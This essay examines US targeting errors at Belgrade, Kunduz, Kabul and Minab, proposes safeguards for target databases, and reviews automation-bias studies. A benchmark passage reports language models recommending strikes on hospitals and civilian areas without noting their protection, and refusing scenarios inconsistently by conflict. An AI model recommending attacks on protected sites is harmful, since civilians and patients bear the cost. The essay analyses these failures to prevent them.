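On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The US government published far more about this error within ten weeks than it has published about Minab in nine months. The main accounts are the *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, which Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering presented in Beijing that June, and the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), which is the testimony of CIA director George Tenet.

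The CIA wanted to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. It had the street address, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti, but the bombs needed coordinates, and none of the three maps that staff consulted showed the building. An intelligence officer found three landmarks about a mile away whose addresses were known and drew lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti, wrongly assuming that house numbers on parallel streets lined up. The method, which soldiers use to work out rough positions on the ground, led to the Chinese embassy, some 300 metres from the real headquarters. Nobody at the three CIA meetings that reviewed the proposed target asked how the officer had located it.

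Staff then searched several databases for embassies, hospitals and other places that pilots had to avoid. All of them still listed the Chinese embassy at its former address in the old part of the city, about four miles away, which it had left in 1996. According to the State Department, the target and "no-hit" databases "were not independently constructed", so they agreed because the old address had passed from one to another, as in the example of the three copied reports. The US military's European Command also checked the coordinates on the target sheet, but only against what mapping analysts had put into the database. Tenet called this a circular process that left the military exposed to a single failure.

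When NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, nobody had entered the embassy's correct location in the databases. The telephone book listed the right address, a 1997 intelligence report gave the location, and American diplomats had visited the building. Satellite images showed no flag or seal.

One intelligence officer questioned the target after coming across the nomination by chance. The officer remembered that the arms agency was a block away and telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the attack. After returning from a training course on 7 May, the officer discovered that the building was on that night's list, but the bomber was already on its way by the time the officer reached someone in Naples. Staff in Europe later said they had understood the officer to mean that the building was still a legitimate target belonging to the same agency. The officer had no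 formal way to stop the strike and depended on reaching the right person by telephone.

In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, the deputy defence secretary, Hamre (1999), told Congress that this target was the only one of some 900 that staff had placed in the wrong building. That count may be too low. The Pentagon had not yet explained 14 of the campaign's 30 incidents of unintended damage, and similar mistakes could have gone unnoticed at ordinary office blocks, which attract less attention than an embassy.

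Tenet blamed priorities more than money. Database upkeep was "low visibility, unrewarding, and unappreciated", and often the first work to stop when resources ran short. Staff built the databases to catalogue targets, so places to avoid received little attention. In a report to Congress the next year, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2000), Tenet called the bombing a "painful wake-up call". Yet Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, Shanahan could barely find people to do it, according to The Decoder.

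The 1999 remedies mostly concerned embassies. Agencies would report whenever one moved, and in future wars the United States would ask other governments where their buildings were, but no government would have told it that a primary school had opened in Minab. Hamre proposed more broadly that each target folder describe how the analyst had located the site, with a stricter standard for city offices than for distinctive sites such as oil refineries. A reviewer who read "estimated from house numbers on parallel streets" would have had an obvious reason to object.

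The two cases need partly different remedies. In Belgrade the target file was only weeks old, and the main error was in locating the building. At Minab the entry was years old, and most accounts suggest the building had changed. Checking the age of the target record would not have prevented the embassy strike, but an independent source on who occupied the building might have prevented both strikes.

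### Expiry dates that block a strike

Target records could have an expiry date that blocks strikes, instead of only triggering the kind of warning that commanders reportedly bypassed before the Iran campaign. Once the evidence behind a record reached a set age, the software would keep the site off every strike list until a named person had examined a recent image and logged its date.

The clock would have to run from the date of the newest evidence, because if it ran from the last approval, staff could renew an entry by rereading it. Senator Kaine wrote in a July 2026 letter that the Minab school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target after the 2019 note. If the clock had run from the last approval, each of those reviews would have reset it, and the block might never have taken effect.

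The routine work looks manageable, since 5,000 fixed sites and a two-year limit would require 2,500 checks a year, or about ten each working day. Letting the work pile up until a crisis would recreate the problem the agencies faced over North Korea. But satellites and analysts are also needed for other work, and genuine military sites would drop off the list whenever the checks fell behind. Commanders would then demand a way to bypass the block, especially if an enemy could launch missiles from one of those sites.

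An emergency override is hard to refuse. It would be safer if it required the commander's name and reasons and worked for only one site at a time, so that nobody could release thousands of expired records with a single order.

Entries on the no-strike list must not expire under the same rule. If a hospital's entry expired, a delay in paperwork would strip the hospital of its protection. An old entry should prompt a check and stay in force until someone completes it.

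### Comparison with public maps and web pages

Some targeting experts favour automatic checks against services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder. Software would search for schools, clinics and places of worship at or near each target and send any conflict to a person. This could have worked at Minab, since Albergotti found that information about the school was publicly available. Such checks would also use evidence from outside the military's own databases, which the Belgrade checks did not.

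The search can only find places that somebody has mapped. In the *DisasterInsight* tests of satellite images, only about 14 per cent of buildings had a usable entry on OpenStreetMap. Coverage is likely to be poorer in villages, in camps for displaced people and for clinics whose staff fear attack. An empty search result is therefore weak evidence that a site is military, and showing it on a display as a green tick would do harm.

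Location errors are another difficulty. A pin may mark the gate of a compound or a nearby street, and software has to match names across languages and spellings. A search radius that is too small misses the school, while one that is too large produces an alert for almost every urban target. The Belgrade telephone book gave the embassy's address, but software would still have had to convert it into coordinates, and the original mistake arose in converting an address. Some maps the Yugoslav government issued after 1996 also did not show the embassy at its new site.

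An enemy could exploit the check by labelling a barracks as a clinic on a map that anyone can edit. Planners could guard against this by saving dated copies of public maps in peacetime, because a clinic that has appeared on the map for eight years is more credible than one added last night. Several websites may have copied the same false entry, so matching entries should count for less than independent reports would. A conflict between the map and the target record should prompt a closer look, but the map alone should not settle the question. Under this rule, false labels would delay the attacker but would not give the barracks lasting protection.

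### Shared location lists and digital emblems

Aid organisations can fill gaps in public maps by sharing their locations through the UN, under the system that Trusilo and Danks criticise. A good list of these locations is an independent source because it comes from people inside the buildings. It goes out of date like any other record, so it needs regular confirmation. It also has to reach the people who shoot. The aircraft that attacked the Kunduz hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 took off without the no-strike list on board.

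A worse danger is that attackers could use shared locations to choose targets. In 2020 a UN Board of Inquiry reported on attacks in north-west Syria on health centres, a school and other sites, some of which had shared their locations through the UN. It found it highly probable that the Syrian government or its allies had carried out several of these attacks. Sharing a location failed to protect the people inside, though the finding does not prove that the attackers used the lists to choose targets, because they had other ways to find a hospital.

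A list of protected sites can prevent mistaken attacks only by forces that want to avoid those sites, and it may help forces that want to hit them find their targets. Hospitals therefore have to judge each warring party's intentions before sharing any information, and a clinic may be missing from the list because it decided that sharing was too risky. Armed forces could make sharing safer by limiting access to the list and logging everyone who opens an entry. The log would not stop an attack, but it would help investigators afterwards.

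The ICRC is developing a digital emblem for the narrower problem of identifying protected computer systems in cyber operations. A hospital's computer system would carry a marker that other software could read, with a cryptographic signature showing who vouched for it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on digital emblems in 2025, and its work continued in 2026.

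The digital emblem would mark computers and data, which may be far from the wards that depend on them, so a missile planner could not use a protected server's network address to find the hospital. Like the painted cross and crescent, it would not cover schools. Aid organisations could use the same technique for location lists, signing and dating each entry. Armies would then know that an entry came from the organisation named on it and that nobody had altered it on the way. They would still have to check whether it was true, since a health ministry could sign a false claim.

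### An audit of the records

Auditors would need to know how often target records are wrong before they could tell whether any of this works. They could draw a random sample of entries of different ages and give the locations, without the recorded labels, to a separate team. That team would consult recent images, public sources and people who know the area to establish what each site was on a fixed date. The auditors would then compare its answers with the database and replace the invented 2 per cent a year with a measured rate for each region and type of site.

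A random sample could easily miss the most serious errors. If one entry in 1,000 is a protected site recorded as military, a sample of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Auditors should therefore also start from known schools and hospitals, preferably ones in former military buildings, and check whether a target record covers the same location. They could also use this search to count how many of these places are missing from the no-strike list.

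Corrections need a separate test, in which auditors could take real changes that analysts have noted in other tools and count the days until the official entry and its copies are updated. Kaine asked Hegseth what formal procedures exist for reporting doubts about a target and for reviewing it afterwards. A timed test would show both whether such procedures exist and whether they work. Auditors could also plant expired records in a training copy of the database and count how often staff renew them without opening a recent image.

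If one regional command adopted expiry dates or map checks a year before another, auditors could compare the two commands' error rates before and after the change. They should also count the genuine military sites each command held back, because a command could avoid mistakenly targeting schools by approving no targets at all.

The DIA should not run this audit alone, since it maintains the database. Its staff also have recent reason to fear reporting unwelcome findings. Cohen reports that the administration dismissed the agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, after a DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes in 2025 had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. GAO would be more independent, but its auditors would need access to the database entries, which they did not examine in 2020. They could publish the error rates and how long corrections take without naming any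 targets.

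## What human reviewers know that sensors do not show

Even when a target record correctly identifies a building as a hospital, deciding whether anyone may attack it requires a reviewer to find out who is using it now and whether it has lost its legal protection. Sensors, records and people can provide different information on each question.

| Question | Sensors | Records | People |
|---|---|---|---|
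| What is the building? | Its shape, yard and gates, and sometimes a large emblem | Its address, past use and no-strike entry | Its name and history, from residents, aid workers or area specialists |
| Who is using it now? | Movement, vehicles, body heat, telephone signals | Little, unless someone has just updated them | Whether the men at the gate are guards, visitors or fighters |
| Has it lost its protection? | Some hostile acts, such as a rocket launch from the roof | Earlier warnings and agreements | Whether an act counts in law, and whether it is still going on |

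Suppose a drone films four armed men at a hospital gate. They may be guards, whom the law allows to carry light weapons. They may be fighters delivering a wounded friend, or part of a unit that has taken over the roof to shoot from. Software can count the men and detect the rifles, but telling the three cases apart takes judgement and knowledge of the context, for example that the hospital employs guards or that its staff fled the day before.

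A nurse or a neighbour may know such things, but neither approves strikes. An officer in a distant headquarters knows them only if somebody passes them on.

### How a hospital or school loses its protection

Under Article 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, a civilian hospital keeps its protection unless someone uses it to commit "acts harmful to the enemy" outside its humanitarian duties. Such acts would include firing from the windows, storing ammunition for fighters or running a military headquarters in the basement. They do not include treating any number of wounded enemy soldiers or keeping the rifles that staff took from them on arrival.

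The attacker must normally give a warning first, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may attack only if the warning is ignored. Troops who come under fire from the building may shoot back without waiting. The patients remain protected even after the hospital loses its protection, so the attacker must still take precautions and weigh the expected harm to them. These duties will often rule out a strike that would destroy the wards.

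No equivalent rule applies to schools. A school becomes a target if its military use meets the general test for a military objective, for example because soldiers have moved in, and stops being a target when that use ends. A rocket launch from the playground last month does not make the school a target today without evidence that the use continues or that someone intends to resume it. If doubt remains, the presumption of civilian use applies.

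A proposal to attack such a site should therefore record the harmful act or military use, who was responsible, when it happened and whether it is continuing. For a hospital, it should also record the warning. A label such as "Taliban hospital" leaves all of this out and may mean only that the doctors treat Taliban patients.

### Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza

Nobody disputes that al-Shifa, in Gaza City, was a hospital when Israeli troops entered it on 15 November 2023. It was the largest in Gaza. Israel said Hamas ran a command centre in and beneath it, and US officials said their own intelligence showed Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad using the site to direct operations and store weapons. Hamas and the hospital's managers denied this. Israel had told people to leave, but doctors replied that moving the most fragile patients, including premature babies, would endanger them.

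Afterwards Israel showed rifles and other equipment that it said its troops had found in the hospital, security-camera footage of hostages arriving there on 7 October, and a tunnel under the grounds. The Washington Post examined the published evidence in December 2023 and concluded that it did not prove that Hamas had used the hospital as a command centre. In January 2024 US officials repeated their assessment and added that the fighters had left days before the troops arrived.

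The published evidence that the hospital had some military use is stronger than the evidence that it housed a headquarters. Weapons at the hospital would count against it if they belonged to active fighters, but not if they had been taken from patients. Underground rooms are weaker evidence than they look, because former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak said Israel had built bunkers there decades earlier. If the fighters had left before the troops went in, their earlier presence could not by itself justify an attack that day.

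Everyone knew what the building was, so better image recognition would not have helped. The dispute was about what people were doing inside and under it, and much of the evidence was secret. A reviewer on the attacking side may be the only person able to test that evidence before an operation, and outsiders may never see enough of it to check the reviewer's judgement.

### Tests of language models on legal questions

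Language models might help by prompting a reviewer to ask whether a site is protected and what could have changed its status. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked each model for a course of action. The scenarios included human shields and military objectives next to protected facilities. Experts in military law wrote the marking checklists, and three language models marked the answers.

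The best of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law in 92 per cent of the places where a constraint applied, and mentioned 90 per cent of the constraints. GPT-5.4 Pro complied in 88.5 per cent. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in 31 to 38.5 per cent, and often recommended strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that they were protected. Compressing the small models further, as an army might to run them in the field, cut one model's compliance to 7.5 per cent. Attacks on protected sites made up 27 per cent of all violations.

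Li and colleagues conclude that models break the law mostly because they fail to identify that it applies. Their evidence is that models that mentioned more constraints also complied more often, but larger models may be better at both. All three models used as markers were among the nine being tested, which weakens the marking. Refusals were a poor guide to legal understanding. The three commercial models refused every scenario from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but none of the nine refused any from the former Soviet region.

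Two other tests point to a gap between knowing rules and applying them. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), the strongest models scored above 93 per cent in most categories of US military doctrine, including the rules on positive identification and hostile intent, but did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), models chose targets over several turns of a simulated conflict. Every model attacked some civilian objects, and breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent.

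Newer models have replaced all of these and probably do better. A harder problem is that *WARBENCH* scenarios normally contain the facts the model needs. If a file wrongly describes a hospital as an enemy-held compound, a model could apply the law perfectly and still recommend the strike. US forces made an error of this kind at Kunduz.

### The attack on the Kunduz hospital, 2015

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, opened a trauma hospital in the northern Afghan city of Kunduz in August 2011. According to MSF's internal review (2015), all sides, including US forces and the Taliban, had agreed that the hospital would treat anyone and that nobody could bring in weapons. US Central Command put the hospital on the no-strike list in October 2014. The Taliban seized the city on 28 September 2015. The next day, MSF emailed the hospital's coordinates again to the US Defense Department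 and the US army in Kabul, and both confirmed receipt.

On 1 October a US official in Washington asked MSF whether large numbers of Taliban were "holed up" in any of its buildings. MSF replied that the hospital was full of patients, including wounded Taliban fighters. MSF estimated that these fighters had made up about half of the 130 patients the day before. Their presence did not affect the hospital's protection, because wounded fighters under treatment are patients.

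Two nights later, Afghan forces planned to clear an Afghan intelligence service compound that the Taliban were believed to hold, about 400 metres from the hospital. A US special forces team was defending a police headquarters nearby after four days of fighting. It was short of food, water and batteries, and had no usable paper maps because its printer produced only "large magenta blobs", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Before the Strike, a Dire Situation*.

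An AC-130 gunship, which circles its target and fires from one side, came to support the team. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) reconstructs the flight from cockpit recordings and interviews. The aircraft took off 69 minutes early, without the usual briefing, and the crew had no ready access to the no-strike list. A communications system failed on the way. The crew had to avoid a missile threat over Kunduz, and the manoeuvre made the sensors less precise.

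When the crew entered the coordinates of the intelligence compound, the camera pointed at an empty field. They looked for a more likely target and found a large walled compound 300 metres away, which was the hospital. The navigator asked the air controller on the ground whether this was the target. The controller asked the ground commander, who asked the Afghans. Nobody at the police headquarters could see the compound, but within fifteen seconds they confirmed that it was the target.

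The crew reported nine men walking about. The controller replied that the Taliban held the compound and that the men were therefore hostile. The investigators found that this breached the command's tactical guidance. The reasoning was also circular, since the controller inferred who the men were from what the building was supposed to be.

The crew then had a good chance to correct the mistake. The aircraft moved directly over the city, where its sensors were more accurate, and an operator entered the coordinates again. This time the camera showed the real target, an intelligence compound that the operator thought looked like a county prison. With two candidates in view, the crew asked the controller for a description, and he described an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. Only the hospital had a northern gate, so the crew let this vague description override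 the correct coordinates and went back to the hospital. One member later wrote that they had known "with 100% certainty" that it was the right place.

The sensor operator called the controller "very vague" and said the crew could not tell whether the people below were supposed to be armed fighters or "just anybody". Nobody on board could see weapons, but the crew did not tell the ground commander. When the controller asked them to "soften" the target, they asked one another what the word meant. Most of their later questions to the ground were about which building to hit and with what, when they should have asked whether this was the right compound.

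The ground commander was also mistaken. The commander heard gunfire, thought the Afghan convoy had reached the target and was pinned down, and authorised the strike to defend it. The convoy was about nine kilometres away and not under fire. The gunship's infrared camera had been following the convoy until an operator turned the camera towards the hospital.

The gunship opened fire at 2.08 a.m. MSF telephoned the NATO mission in Afghanistan at 2.19. Someone then radioed the crew to check that the trauma centre, which the caller believed lay south of the target, was undamaged. The crew answered that all their fire had hit the T-shaped building and its compound, which were in fact the trauma centre. At 2.33 an officer matched the coordinates to the hospital, and the firing stopped about five minutes later, after 211 rounds. MSF's staff remember the attack lasting an hour or more, and its telephone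 log includes a message at 2.56 insisting that the strikes stop. The two timelines have not been reconciled. The investigators counted at least 30 dead, and MSF's later statement, *Kunduz*, gives 42, including 14 staff.

CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* attributes the strike to human error compounded by faulty procedures and equipment, and states that the hospital had no red cross or red crescent readily visible to the crew at night. MSF had laid two of its own flags on the roof the day before the strike. The hospital was also one of the few buildings in the city with full electric light, so someone who knew Kunduz might have recognised it from the lights alone.

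In MSF's *Reveals the view from inside the hospital before, during & after airstrikes*, general director Christopher Stokes said that from inside the hospital the attack seemed intended "to kill and destroy", but conceded that MSF did not know what had happened in the cockpit. The recordings favour the official account that the crew did not know it was attacking a hospital, since a crew that knew would have had little reason to keep asking which gate and which building the controller meant. But an unintended attack can still be reckless. CENTCOM says commanders did not treat the failures as a war crime because the term is typically reserved for intentional acts. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, reply that several international courts have accepted recklessness as criminal intent.

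### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

At Kunduz, the people with the most useful knowledge were outside the aircraft. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, a US team watched one car for about eight hours and grew more confident in a false account of it. Three days earlier, a bomber had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans at the city's airport. CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), the transcript of a press briefing, describes more than 60 reports of imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike. Several of them mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul.

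Shortly before 9 a.m. a white Corolla driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, stopped at a compound that analysts linked to the local branch of Islamic State. The men in the car collected a bag, picked up a colleague and drove to the organisation's office. During the day they unloaded bags and jugs, made another stop and then loaded the car with water jugs, which the team took for explosives. In the late afternoon Ahmadi dropped off the last passenger and drove into a family courtyard three kilometres from the airport. A man walked up to the car, and the team took him for an accomplice. Two minutes after the car arrived, a missile killed ten people, seven of them children.

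Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the 29 August strike and blamed errors in execution "combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes, or to interpret new evidence so that it fits. In Said's example, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, the team thought a computer bag handed over that day was significant because the airport bomber had used one.

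Ordinary acts can add up to a strong but false case if a team overrates each one as evidence. Suppose that after a car stops at the suspected compound, the odds that it carries a bomb are 1 to 20. The team then sees six acts, such as loading jugs or collecting a bag, each of which is 1.2 times as likely from a bomber as from an aid worker. Together these multiply the odds by 1.2⁶, or about 3, which raises the chance of a bomb to 13 per cent. If the team instead treats each act as three times as likely from a bomber, it multiplies the odds by 3⁶, or 729, and the chance appears to be 97 per cent. Longer surveillance makes this worse because the team sees more acts it can misread.

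The suspicion had some basis. McKenzie said militants fired rockets at the airport from the first compound the next day. In Said's view, the intelligence was probably sound, but the team wrongly tied it to a particular house and car.

McKenzie said this "was not a rushed strike", but also told reporters that the team had not had time to study the normal pattern of life around the target. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that Said thought the compressed timetable had made careful analysis difficult. Both descriptions can be true, because even eight hours of watching a car leaves little time to find out who owns it. The support teams operating the drones could add context only through a secure chat. A later study of the video found signs of a child in the courtyard two minutes before the strike.

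The false account persisted after the strike because the fireball was larger than the team expected from the missile, and officials took this as proof that the car had held explosives. Later analysis found that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car. Drawing on US military assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties, Hathaway and Khan treat secondary explosions as a separate category of targeting mistake.

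A 2026 Just Security article suggested that software trained to recognise car bombs might have nominated as targets the Corolla in Kabul and a car struck in southern Lebanon in November 2023. An Israeli missile hit the second car after a family had loaded it with water jugs, killing a grandmother and three granddaughters. The article offers no evidence that software selected either car, and the published findings on Kabul describe errors that people can make without software. The similarity of the two strikes is still a good reason to test whether targeting software treats loading a car as a sign of a bomb.

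### When context helps and when it misleads

Context is most useful when it could prove the suspicion wrong, as the address of Ahmadi's aid office might have done in Kabul. But in Kunduz, the belief that the Taliban controlled a compound made anyone inside look hostile, and nothing the nine men did could easily have cleared them. A team can guard against this by writing down, before it starts watching, what it would expect to see if the target were civilian. Children in the yard or an hour without a visible weapon would then count as evidence that it is.

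Specific knowledge, such as "this building is the MSF hospital", is also safer than a general picture of the enemy because somebody can check it. The ground commander believed that the west of Kunduz was "swarming with insurgents", but this was not information about any particular building. When investigators reviewed aerial video, they found insurgents attacking from that side but the streets otherwise empty. Local informants can lie or settle scores, so their reports need checking too, preferably by someone who has not already heard what the team suspects.

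Said recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better information sharing and a better check for civilians, but only for urgent defensive strikes in cities. The first two would be at least as useful for fixed buildings, where a false account can persist for years. Some checks take very little time even in an emergency. The Kunduz crew could have read the coordinates of the building in their sights to a headquarters that had the no-strike list, but they did so only seconds before they opened fire.

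## Whether reviewers notice when the software is wrong

Some staff reportedly showed automation bias towards Maven before the Minab strike. Psychologists divide this bias into two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by acting on a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which a person rejects a machine's correct advice.

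If the software proposes targets, automation bias may lead reviewers to approve a school that the software has misclassified as a military target. If it instead warns that a target may be a school, the danger is algorithm aversion, because reviewers may dismiss the warning.

During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to faults in the system's automated tracking and in its equipment for telling friend from foe. They also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

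In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. Such cases show that people can cause deaths both by following wrong advice and by rejecting correct advice, but not how often they make either error. To measure that, researchers have to give many people advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often they accept or reject it.

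### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to take part for a small amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had some university education and had taken part in an earlier survey in nine countries.

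Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. A guide showed them which wing taper, wing tips and tail to look for. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with either ten or seven seconds for each. They then usually received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

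The researchers measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could still check the advice against the picture. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
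| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice, in wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the trials in the table's first row, including the half or so in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. The adjusted rates are a better guide to how often bad advice gets past a reviewer, because they come from a statistical model of the trials with wrong advice. The model allows for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the adjusted rates, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians, do not overlap.

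Even the adjusted rates probably understate how often wrong advice misled people who had the right answer. The wrong-advice trials seem to include some in which the participant had already chosen the same wrong answer. These participants could not switch to it, so their trials count as ones in which the advice did no harm. In targeting, such false agreement also matters because it can make an analyst more confident in a mistake.

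### What the 45 per cent counts

Both groups apparently failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues report as algorithm aversion. But that figure seems to include every trial in which the advice was correct and the participant did not change their answer. Many of those participants would already have had the right answer.

A rough calculation suggests how much this matters. If the advice was right in half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, and 229 of those count as aversion, the cadets switched in only about 29. They had scored 77 per cent in practice, and if they did equally well in these trials, they were already right in about 199 of the 258. The advice could have helped in the other 59, and they ignored it in about 30 of those, or half.

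By the same calculation, civilians, who scored 52 per cent in practice, ignored useful advice about four times in five. These estimates could be far from the true figures, because the practice rounds had no time limit and people probably did worse when timed. They do show that the groups can differ greatly even when their figures are nearly identical. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

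Another result suggests that the cadets used advice more sensibly than the civilians did. Some participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others that it was still in testing. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials with the well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent with the one still in testing. Civilians switched at nearly the same rate with both, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

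### How far the cadets' results carry over to targeting

Cadets did better than civilians of the same age, but the study cannot show that military training was the reason. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when young people had far more experience of AI. The cadets were also more likely to be men and to have studied science or engineering. They were better at the task before they saw any advice, and people who can see the right answer can more easily reject bad advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only crudely.

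The task was also easier for reviewers than targeting is. Participants had a guide to the right answer and gave their own judgement before they saw the advice. An officer who works down a list of recommended targets sees the recommendation first. There is no guide that uses three features to tell a school in a former barracks from a barracks, and the evidence that would correct a mistake may be in an older image or on a website that nobody has opened.

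The experiment did not test errors of omission, because participants without a recommendation never got a chance to revise their answers. The error at Minab may have been partly one of omission. Maven's recommendation encouraged an error of commission, but no account describes an alert that identified the building as a school. A reviewer had to look for the play area and the separate entrances unprompted.

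### Knowledge of AI and stated trust

In the earlier survey, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. The results roughly matched. People with the least background in AI switched to follow the AI 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent around the middle of the scale and fell to 16 per cent among people with the most background.

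The curve measures switching, which is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so a group that switches less may be more discerning or just more stubborn. One further result favours discernment. Among participants who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI used the advice more accurately, at nearly 70 per cent compared with about 50. However, only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the survey is weak evidence about specialists.

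The study is better evidence of why people follow AI advice. Participants who identified every practice aircraft correctly switched their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who identified none. Participants also switched more often on the harder aircraft. People therefore rely on the AI most when they are least able to check it, which is worrying when an image does not show what a site is used for.

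Senior officers reported less trust in military AI when it was less precise, acted without human control or caused more civilian deaths. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a military AI system in a fictional war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied these three features and six others. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 where people and software shared control and 0.59 where the software acted alone. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with average trust falling to 0.47 at the highest level of deaths.

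One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." These answers are evidence against the idea that officers defer to machines on principle. They are much weaker evidence about whether the same officers would catch an error, because the officers read descriptions that included each system's precision and the number of civilians it killed. At a real headquarters, an officer may have good reason to think a system is accurate and still receive a wrong recommendation from it.

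### Experienced radiologists and wrong advice

The closest civilian parallel to an image analyst is a radiologist, who also examines pictures for signs that are easy to miss. In Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists read 50 breast X-rays and sorted them into the standard categories doctors use to decide what to do next. An AI system suggested a category for each X-ray. Its suggestions were all correct for the first ten, which established the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

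| Experience | Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who had practised for more than 15 years on average, got more than half of the X-rays wrong when the software's suggestion was wrong, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. That group had only five readers, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the drop in accuracy is too large to dismiss.

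The table compares right advice with wrong advice, so each gap combines the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones. The "AI" was also simulated, and for this reason *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the figures do not transfer directly to clinical practice. A real product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time would soon lose its users' trust, but in the experiment the errors came in one short session, after participants had formed a good impression of the system.

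A smaller experiment had more encouraging results for experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked aneurysms that did not exist. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23 per cent with it. The figure fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced readers.

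*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews 37 user studies of software that helps people analyse data and make decisions. These studies also disagreed on whether experts showed automation bias, even where the software worked in much the same way, suggesting one option for the person to accept or refuse. Ziadeh and Knoche blame vague descriptions of the task, tests without a realistic setting and too little testing on the people who would use the software. They also conclude that experts depend less on the software's explanation of a particular recommendation, because they can often decide from the raw data.

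If that is right, experience would help an analyst who studies the images notice the software's errors more than it would help a senior officer who sees only a summary. Even after decades of service, the officer may lack the skill needed to check the software.

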